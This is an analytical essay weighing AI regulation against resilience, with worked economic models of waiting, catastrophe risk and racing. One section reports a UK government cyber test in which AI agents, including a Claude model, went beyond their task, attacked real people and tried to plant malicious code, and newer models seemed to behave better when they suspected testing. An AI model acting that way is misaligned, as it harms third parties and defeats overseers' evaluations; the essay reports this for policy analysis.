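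Under this distinction, requirements to report large training runs are process rules, and a ban on training is a substantive one. The AI Kill Switch Act contains both kinds. Casper and colleagues would have developers document whether they have a way to shut a system down. Lieu's bill needs more justification because it would make developers build one and let a Cabinet secretary order them to use it.

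Their historical argument is weaker. They compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's campaign against regulation in the 1960s. But by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was denying existing evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Other historical cases support the opposite conclusion. Winter and Bullock, for example, think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

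The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, one of the criticised articles, was written by 17 researchers and asks for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies. It also calls for a registry, monitoring and incident reports, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gives regulators no particular role in these measures. They also object that five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose. Readers should know about those ties but judge the argument on its merits.

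Opponents might say that reporting rules lead to harsher ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers that harsher rules were necessary, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. This is convincing for incident reports but less so for a register of who owns which chips, because a later government could use the register to seize the chips even if no one had learned anything about the risk.

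### The argument for postponing regulation

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, McGinnis (2022) argues against regulating existential risk until regulators know more. He says they can't tell which lines of research are dangerous, so they would obstruct useful work. He adds that national rules might give rogue states an advantage, and that international rules would fail because it is difficult or impossible to verify that another country has stopped a line of research. He considers the benefits of AI certain and the existential risk neither imminent nor probable. He would instead subsidise AI that poses no such threat, which he expects to build up knowledge of the dangers.

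The chapter appeared four months before ChatGPT, and its claim about verification now needs qualifying. Inspectors can count chips, so a limit on large training runs is easier to check than a ban on a research topic. The claim is still a strong objection to the part of the draft treaty that restricts research into better algorithms, because officials would have to decide which algorithms were dangerous, and McGinnis thinks they can't. But if officials can't recognise dangerous research, they also can't be sure that his proposed subsidies would fund the safe kind.

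Alexander replies that ignorance is no reason to relax. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* illustrates this with Cowen's column of 3 March 2020, which described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the rising case numbers, while "base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes are rare and that the world is hard to model. Cowen didn't choose between them, though he said his concerns were rising. Within weeks the growthers were proved right. One example can't show which approach works better on average, and base-raters are right about most scares, but a government that always sides with them will act too late when they are wrong.

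Winter and Bullock reply, more practically, that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years. A government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable may be too late for a measured response and may rush into harsh or incompetent regulation. But they share McGinnis's doubts about detailed rules written in advance. Congress passed a law on home audio taping in 1992, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once.

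### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect its economic effects to unfold over decades. In May 2026 they returned to the subject in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which sets out what is wrong with "extraordinary" government interventions. Such an intervention has up to three marks:

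- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harms that somebody expects rather than harms that have occurred.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these marks a policy has, the stronger the case for it must be. It also needs a stronger case if a less restrictive alternative would work.

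The draft treaty is extraordinary in two of the test's three ways, because it is highly precautionary and would bind every laboratory with more than 16 advanced chips. Countries would, however, join it through ordinary ratification. Lieu's shutdown order would follow an incident and apply to a company whose own system was involved, but a single official would issue it, and three of the four kinds of incident that could trigger it require no damage. The June export-control directive against Anthropic's models was arguably extraordinary in all three ways.

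Kapoor and Narayanan make two main arguments against relying on such measures. The first is that they are brittle. Controls on nuclear weapons have needed inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they worked as well as they did because a bomb requires enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the techniques are widely known and, they think, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most. A society that depended on one barrier would be vulnerable if a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train.

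This underrates chips, which are a physical bottleneck for now because so few companies can make them. The disagreement is about how much time the bottleneck can gain. Export controls that leave China free to develop its own models may gain only months. A treaty that included China could gain much more, at least until better algorithms made the limit less effective, which its drafters expect.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that controls escalate. To keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps access to closed models, and might end up licensing each release or limiting where researchers can travel. They ask supporters of controls where they would stop. Scher and colleagues have partly answered. They would restrict the publication and teaching of some research, which supports the worry about escalation.

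Governments sometimes narrow or abandon restrictions they have proposed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, but the eventual law covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also gave up trying to restrict encryption software. In other cases the powers stayed, as with the expansion of FBI surveillance that terrorism with dynamite helped to bring about.

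Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on making attacks less harmful. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their code automatically and issued fixes faster, and nobody restricted access to computers. Programs that find vulnerabilities far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to the systems being tested. For AI, they propose having expert teams probe the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and extending rewards for reporting flaws beyond the technology industry. They would also screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

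They acknowledge that the internet's defences took time to catch up, and that for a while 15-year-olds could knock out major shopping sites. They also acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which they think the US government is poor at. That is a serious problem for their plan, because if Congress won't pay to protect hospitals, the alternative to controls is very little protection. They note that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but taxpayers and hospitals would have to pay instead, and the essay doesn't estimate how much.

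Resilience and restrictions can also work together. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. Anthropic limited access in roughly this way in April 2026, when it gave a model with strong hacking skills to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

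### What if the attacker is the AI?

The second Knight essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls the 2025 essay one of the best and wisest he has read about AI, then asks what happens if it is wrong. He describes the possibility that AI will begin to improve itself, and contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will begin to improve itself by 2028 at 60%.

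According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because new abilities emerge that even its developers didn't expect. He thinks this justifies extraordinary rules, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. They complain that he doesn't say which rules he has in mind, and the drawbacks of an unspecified policy are hard to weigh.

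The AI Futures Project objects more specifically that ordinary defences are designed for ordinary attackers. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everybody else, and says a good password will stop everybody else but nothing will stop Mossad. Normal cybersecurity works because defenders know which of their tools they can trust, attackers spend limited effort on any one target, and the police and courts survive the attack. A highly capable AI system with hostile goals might break all three assumptions. A hospital, for example, might be relying on that system, or a copy of it, for protection.

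The objection is strongest against software defences. Some physical defences would still be useful, because a laboratory that refuses to make a dangerous virus hinders anyone who orders one, human or AI. But a capable system could look for a laboratory that doesn't check its orders. The objection also counts against an emergency shutdown power, since a system that can defeat every hospital's defences might also be able to prevent a shutdown. It is therefore a better argument for slowing development, or for stopping before anyone trains such a system.

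Kapoor and Narayanan think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, and they expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI through methods such as audits and monitoring. If they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would be harmful, and they expect concentrated control over AI to worsen problems such as inequality. If they are wrong, better software would still leave hospitals defenceless against a hostile superintelligence. Each side's policy would do badly if the other side were right, so a government would like to find out which side is right before committing to a policy.

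Kapoor and Narayanan say something similar about catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a powerful AI system pursues goals nobody intended. They call this risk "speculative", meaning that it might really be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements ruled that out. The AI Futures Project denies that one can separate speculative risks from ordinary ones, and notes that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. But if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that research could settle the question, that is a reason to hold back until it does.

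### What waiting is worth

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Suppose a government must decide whether to let companies build a new kind of AI that has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 100, and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 500. Proceeding is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 on average, while never building it is worth 0.

Now suppose the government can wait a year, which lowers its payoff by 5. If it learns during the year whether the AI is safe, it will proceed in the good case and stop in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85. If it learns nothing, it faces the same gamble as before with 5 less, so waiting is worth 35.

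| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Proceed at once | 40 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 35 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 85 |
| Wait for a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones | 66 |
| Proceed at once with an off switch that prevents the loss in 80% of bad cases | 80 |

Delay is worthwhile only if the government learns something from it. In this example, waiting a year is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that it will reveal the truth. A longer delay needs a better chance. If the loss from waiting were 40 instead of 5, the government would need to be more than 80% confident of getting an answer. Anyone who distrusts the 10% risk estimate can use a simple break-even analysis to find how high the risk must be before never building the system is the better choice, which here is about 17%.

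The value of waiting also depends on other countries. Suppose the government waits, learns that the AI is dangerous and stops. If a rival builds it anyway and the disaster spreads everywhere, waiting has achieved nothing and is again worth 35. If there is an even chance that the rival also stops, waiting is worth 60. A halt by one country is therefore worth much less than a halt that others join. Economists have included similar considerations in formal models of delay.

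The last row of the table shows why someone who opposes a pause might support Lieu's bill. An off switch lets development continue and keeps the option of stopping later. In the example, it is worth almost as much as a year that reveals everything. But that assumes the switch works in four bad cases out of five. If it works in only one in five, the figure falls from 80 to 50.

Winter and Bullock apply this way of thinking to government as a whole, without the arithmetic. Under their "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost unlimited money on expertise, information and legal authority, so that they could regulate well if it became necessary. They argue that a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the expense many times over. The argument works for money, because the expense is small compared with the stakes.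 It works less well for legal authority, because a government that acquires a power to keep its options open can also use that power for other purposes.

### What people have learned since 2023

The world has in effect been running the experiment for more than three years, and the economic evidence so far mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Thompson noted in May 2026 that American growth was average, that unemployment was under 5% and that employment and pay had risen even for radiologists, whose work seemed easy to automate. But a government can learn little about attacks from this evidence because, as Kapoor and Narayanan say themselves, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works.

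In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 20 points on the same measure in spring 2025. A tie doesn't refute the prediction, but another year of similar progress would.

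Evidence about dangerous behaviour has grown faster. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the conditions as deliberately permissive. The agents had internet access, and the institute had turned off the filters that block cyber misuse. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations, according to Constellation Research's report on the institute's findings. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project.

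iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the project's developer rejected the code and that the institute has found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 is available only to invited organisations, and the institute said its test didn't reflect how they use the model. The institute is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to its tests.

A model might behave this way because it believes it is in a simulation. That explanation is plausible for four other incidents that Anthropic has described, in which an evaluation told Claude it had no internet access but a configuration mistake had connected it. It fits the British case less well. In replays of the scenario described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was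 a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

Supporters of precaution see this as the kind of warning they have been asking governments to heed. A leading model attacked strangers without being told to, even though it had identified them as real. Supporters of resilience can answer that the ordinary defence worked, because a developer read the code and rejected it. Both are fair readings of a small episode. The rejection is encouraging, but thousands of agents could approach thousands of developers, some of whom would be less careful. Nobody can derive a probability of catastrophe from 10 runs out of 122, because they come from a single challenge with the safeguards off.

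The episode best fits the argument of Casper and colleagues. Microsoft had kept its findings about Bing Chat to itself. This time the public learned what happened, how often and under what conditions, because a government had set up a body to run such tests and publish the results. This did not require a ban first. But the information hasn't settled the policy dispute. James Pethokoukis, a commentator who favours light regulation, had already written in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026) that an earlier Mythos model had changed the political debate but not the right answer.

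In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may behave better when they suspect they are being watched. This matters to anyone who wants to wait for better evidence. In the worked example, a year's delay is worth 66 if the test catches 80% of dangerous systems. If models learn to recognise the test and it catches only 20%, the delay is worth 36, and the government would do better to go ahead without waiting.

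## What economic and engineering models of the risk show

The worked example about waiting used an assumed 10% chance of disaster to work out what a government should do. Most economic models of AI catastrophe also start with an assumed probability. An economist adds assumptions about growth and the value of life, then calculates how much risk to accept or how much to spend on prevention. These models only partly meet Cowen's demand because they estimate the value of prevention without estimating how likely the harm is.

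Engineers approach the second question by breaking a specific harm, such as a cyberattack, into steps and estimating each one. This works best where someone has counted how often the steps succeed.

### Trading growth against extinction

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Jones, a Stanford economist, asks how many years society should keep running it. When it stops, the growth and the danger both end, and the survivors keep the income they have reached. One more year is worthwhile as long as

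δ × v ≤ g

Here δ is the chance of extinction in a year, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss to society from another year of AI, and the right side is the gain. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6. At 10% growth, a yearly risk above 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%, is therefore too high from the start.

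If the risk is 1% a year, society should continue until v reaches 10. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them, and the answer depends heavily on how quickly this happens. Suppose first that every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. Then v rises by 1 whenever the natural logarithm of income rises by 1. To reach 10, v must rise by 4, so income must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% growth. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society would accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

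Now suppose that extra income loses its value faster, so that v equals 7 times income minus 1, with today's income set at 1. Then v reaches 10 when income is 1.57 times today's level. Income takes four and a half years to grow that much, and society accepts a total risk of 4%.

| How fast extra income loses value | Yearly risk | Years of AI | Income at the end | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
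| Slowly (γ = 1) | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Slowly (γ = 1) | 2% | 0 | Today's | 0% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

When γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit. An average American today has 6 units of satisfaction, and infinite wealth would raise that to 7. That person should therefore refuse a gamble for immediate infinite wealth if the chance of death is more than one in seven. Poorer people have more to gain and should be more willing to gamble, so a halt that suits rich countries might not suit poor ones.

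Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". In the first two rows, doubling that risk changes the answer from 40 years of AI to none. A refereed journal published the paper a year later as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*.

### The price of prevention

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from Covid. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. The rule he derives is

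s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

To estimate s, the share of income to spend on prevention, Jones multiplies three numbers. They are the risk, δ; the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, η; and the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption, V. American regulators value a life at about $10 million and consumption is about $56,000 a person, so V is roughly 180. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the result is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Jones concludes that it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

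Jones's fuller model assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would halve the removable part, and spending a second year's GDP would halve it again. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which adds up to 1.58 years of GDP over the decade and cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.67%.

That result fails a simple check. GDP is about $85,000 a person, so spending 1.58 years of it costs each person about $134,000. Cutting someone's chance of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The draft of March 2025 appears to mix its units by counting ten years of spending but measuring the value of life against a single year's income, which overstates the value of prevention tenfold. With the units matched, the same assumptions justify no spending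 until the initial risk reaches about 2.4%, and they make 15.8% of GDP the right amount to spend at a risk of 10%.

The same problem affects Jones's 10 million simulations, in which he drew the risk at random from between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

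A simpler claim in the paper still holds. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending around 5% of GDP a year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows what it would take to do that. The mistake in the fuller version also illustrates why Cowen wants models written down, because a reader can find it with a calculator, which is rarely possible with an essay.

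### How much danger a planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, combine both of Jones's questions. "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. They build it from four steps:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The first probability, p₁, is the chance that somebody builds AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people. p₂ is the chance that this AI takes over the important decisions, and p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human survival. p₄ is the chance that an AI whose goals were good at first goes wrong later and resists correction. If each is 50%, the probability of disaster is 12.5% from AI whose goals conflict with human survival from the start and 6.25% from AI that goes wrong later, or about 19% in total.

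Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the four steps. They chose numbers that reproduce well-known people's overall estimates, and they warn readers not to attribute the numbers for the individual steps to those people. The formula therefore provides no independent evidence about how likely a disaster is.

Their main calculation compares two futures. In one, AI never takes over and consumption grows at 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and either kills everyone at once, with probability p, or makes consumption grow at 30% a year for ever. If the first future is worth W₀ and the good version of the second is worth W₁, a planner should accept the gamble only if

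p ≤ 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

With a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 45% if γ is 1, 0.28% if γ is 1.5 (between the first two cases in Jones's table), and about 0.001% if γ is 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of individual behaviour put γ above 1. They admit that nobody knows whether a number that describes people's saving and investment also describes how humanity should treat extinction.

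The 0.28% figure also depends on how well off people already are. The formula measures consumption in multiples of the minimum people need to survive. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks like a figure in dollars a year with the minimum set at one dollar. In the formula, people that far above subsistence already have more than 99% of the satisfaction that wealth can bring, so extra wealth from AI would add almost nothing. If they consumed 100 times the minimum, the same formula would allow a risk of about 6%, roughly 20 times as high. A planner would still reject AI at many of the risk levels that experts estimate.

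Growiec and Prettner then ask what share of their consumption people would permanently give up to make AI completely safe. They use a γ of 1 here, which favours taking risks. People would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They would give up at least 10% to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction followed, if they survive, by a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. This result is more robust than the first. With consumption at 100 times subsistence, the lowest figure falls from about 12% to about 6%.

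The paper presents the 10% figure as applying even to the low estimate of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses the danger. This is misleading because the calculation assumes that AI has already taken over. LeCun's overall estimate is below 0.01%, and in the paper's illustration it is that low largely because the chance of a takeover is only 1%.

### Counting the people who die in the meantime

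Jones found one important exception to his cautious results. If AI cures diseases, large risks can be worth taking even when extra income matters little, because longer lives and lost lives are measured in the same units. Bostrom, who used the image of an urn of inventions to argue for monitoring, has since used this exception to argue for developing AI quickly.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", namely ageing. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Import AI, 2026). His models include progress in safety research, quality of life and the discounting of later years, and suggest that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

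In a simple calculation, whether delaying superintelligence saves lives depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay saves more of today's people than it loses only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of delay lowers it by 2 points and is clearly worthwhile. Delay stops being worthwhile after ten years, when the risk has fallen to about 7%. But if research cuts the risk by only a hundredth each year, the first year lowers it by just 0.2 points, and by this measure society should go ahead at once and accept the 20% risk.

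The case for delay depends as much on how fast safety research progresses as on how dangerous AI is. Bostrom often finds it best to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This approach fits the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late much better than it fits the draft treaty. It also requires someone able to enforce a pause when competition is most intense.

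Bostrom's argument deliberately counts only people who are alive now. Anyone who cares about future generations should accept far less risk, since extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay would only make them wait. In the online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that judging the best timing overall would require considering other important factors, and he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

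### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman gave one of the first formal arguments for adopting AI slowly, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They study a technology that could bring large benefits and large damage, while society gradually learns which to expect. In Jones's summary, delaying adoption can be best if the damage is partly irreversible. The earlier table on waiting follows the same reasoning.

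But people learn about some dangers only by using a technology, so a society that waits learns little about them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a company chooses each period how far to scale up its technology and cannot scale it back down. The company gains more than society does if the technology succeeds, or suffers less if it fails, so it is too willing to take risks. The regulator knows no more than the company and may know much less. They look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome across everything the company might know or want.

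The answer is a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. In symbols, if ℓ is the scale the company chooses and L is the current limit, then

penalty = 0 if ℓ ≤ L, and infinite if ℓ > L

The regulator sets the limit, L, at the scale it would choose if it were running the company with only its own information. A company that goes up to the limit therefore does as well for society as the regulator could have done. A company that stops short must have learned something discouraging or want to wait for more information. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, anything too risky for the company is also too risky for society, so society gains from the company's caution. The regulator also never has a reason to go back on this rule later, an advantage that a tax would lack.

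Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this without using numbers, so the result doesn't depend on an estimate of the risk. For the same reason, a regulator can't use it to decide whether the limit should be 10²⁴ FLOP or 10²⁸. They leave where to set the limit, and how to monitor and enforce it, to democratic debate. They think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because scaling up has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

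The assumption that a company cannot scale back down matters for the shutdown debate because a reliable off switch would make scaling up easier to reverse, and the regulator could then allow more of it. An AI model that could copy itself to places where no one could shut it down would justify a lower limit on scaling.

### Why a high risk might not stop a race

A planner who finds the danger too great can stop, but competing companies may carry on even if they agree with the planner, because a company that drops out remains exposed to the risks its rivals take.

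Suppose one company is certain to build dangerous AI, with a 30% chance of disaster, and a second is deciding whether to compete. The second company values winning at 100 and a disaster at −500. If it stays out, its expected loss is 0.3 × 500 = 150. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 31%, but it has an even chance of winning if there is no disaster, so its expected loss is (0.31 × 500) − (0.5 × 0.69 × 100) = 120.5. Joining is therefore better than staying out, even though the company would much prefer that nobody raced. It faces most of the danger either way, so the level of danger hardly affects its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that a higher risk of existential catastrophe does not stop the race.

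*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety lowers the chance of disaster if it does. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry shifts towards speed, and disaster becomes more likely once a company succeeds. The paper also finds a critical market size above which companies race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off.

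In the model, giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner. Whether it also makes a disaster more likely once the technology arrives depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A government that limited everyone's compute could therefore make the outcome safer in some markets and more dangerous in others. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can all improve the outcome in some conditions. The case for government intervention holds even if any one company has good intentions, but governments would still have to find out which conditions they are in.

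### Keeping both a risk ceiling and a deadline

The AI Futures Project wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without letting China take the lead. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests whether a government could promise both. The monthly hazard in Gan's model is

hazard = [h + k × speed] × e^(−S)

The danger of having a model of a given ability in use is h, and the danger of each step towards a more capable model is k. A company that is advancing therefore adds a danger of k × speed each month. Both dangers halve each time S, the accumulated stock of safety knowledge, rises by 0.69.

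Slowing down therefore helps only if researchers use the time to build up safety knowledge (S). The delay itself spreads the steps over more months without reducing their total danger, and it prolongs exposure to models already in use. In Gan's main scenario, the final model without any safety knowledge would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Bringing it down to the ceiling would take about 5.8 halvings of the danger. Each halving would take 2.9 months if a company put all its compute into safety research, so the company would need at least 17.2 months.

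The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 months of normal development plus a year's delay. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum would double to more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. The same is true at any productivity below 57% of Gan's assumption.

Gan also finds a policy that comes close to this theoretical limit. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This keeps both promises as long as productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would get nothing for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

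The fall from 75% to 8% is weaker support for a pause than it appears, because Gan took both the danger and the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan treated the group's risk ceiling as a year-long pause and calculated how productive research would have to be to produce the fall to about 40% that the group expects. Each month of ordinary safety work would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger, a rate nobody has measured. Gan says the numbers show what the group's judgements imply and "are not estimates". The model can still be used to test proposals, since a government that can't rule out low productivity shouldn't promise both a strict ceiling and a short delay.

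A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from development. Taking it from customers leaves the development schedule unchanged, while taking it from development delays every new model. Gan calculates that if customers gave up about two months' worth of services, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk were lower. Letting the company slow its development as well would improve these figures by at most one percentage point. If Gan's assumptions are right, a government could get a good part of the benefit without stopping anyone's training runs, but auditors would again have to tell safety research from capability research.

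### Where the probabilities come from

The inputs to these models are mostly opinions, and the opinions span almost the whole range from zero to one.

| Whose estimate | Probability | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | AI catastrophe |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 0.38% | AI catastrophe |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | About 3% | AI's share of the risk of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 |
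| Survey of AI researchers | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | Existential catastrophe from AI |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher | About 10% | AI's share of the risk of extinction by 2100 |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group | 25% | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 50% | AI catastrophe |
| AI Futures Project | 75% | Irreversible AI takeover if nobody slows development |
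| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | AI catastrophe |

Growiec and Prettner collected most of these figures, and took those for LeCun, the superforecasters, Hinton and Yudkowsky from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause. The figures don't all measure the same risk. The AI Futures Project's 75% covers about 18 months after AI learns to automate software engineering, and assumes that companies proceed at full speed. Someone who accepts that figure could still put the overall risk much lower if they expect governments to intervene or the technology to stall.

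Some of the methods also have known weaknesses. A Metaculus forecaster who predicts human survival can't lose points for being wrong, because no one would be alive to score the forecast. Growiec and Prettner also cite research that found two camps among AI experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Part of the disagreement came from how familiar the experts were with the main arguments about AI safety. If experts fall into two camps, the median answer in a survey may describe a view that few of them hold.

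The spending justified by Jones's model depends on the risk estimate used. With the model's units matched, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% justifies no spending. The researchers' median estimates of 5% and 10% justify spending 8.3% and 15.8% of GDP a year, if the danger falls within the next decade. An economist can use the model to work out what a government should do if it accepts one of these estimates, but not to determine which estimate it should accept.

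### Building a probability from steps

Reactor engineers work out the chance of a meltdown from how often individual pumps, valves and operators fail. For a cyberattack, the basic equation is

expected yearly harm = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success

In an example with invented numbers, criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks on hospitals a year. They get into the network in 20% of attempts, take control of important systems in 25% of those cases, and then defeat the hospital's backups in 40% of the cases where they have control. Multiplying the three percentages gives each attempt a 2% chance of success, or 20 successful attacks a year. At $5 million each, the annual harm is $100 million.

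If AI lets criminals make twice as many attempts and doubles their chance of getting in, they succeed in 4% of 2,000 attempts. Those 80 attacks cost $400 million a year, which is $300 million more than without AI. A critic might answer that hospitals will also use AI to repair their software. If that brings the chance of getting in back down to 20%, the total falls to $200 million. The two sides then disagree only about the chance of getting in, and they could settle that by tracking attacks on hospitals.

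Police and insurers know roughly how many attacks succeed and what they cost, and testers can measure how often an AI model completes a particular step. Experts have to estimate the other numbers, especially how much a model that scores well in tests would help a criminal attack a real network with people defending it. A careful modeller asks several experts for ranges, draws a number from each range thousands of times, and reports the spread of results.

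Risk estimates often go wrong by treating the steps of an attack as independent. If half of all hospitals have weak networks and half have weak backups, multiplying the two gives a quarter of hospitals where an attacker can defeat both defences. If badly run hospitals are weak at everything, the true figure is closer to half. AI makes the risk harder to estimate, because a model that is unusually good at one step is probably good at the others, and an attacker can use the same model on every hospital at once.

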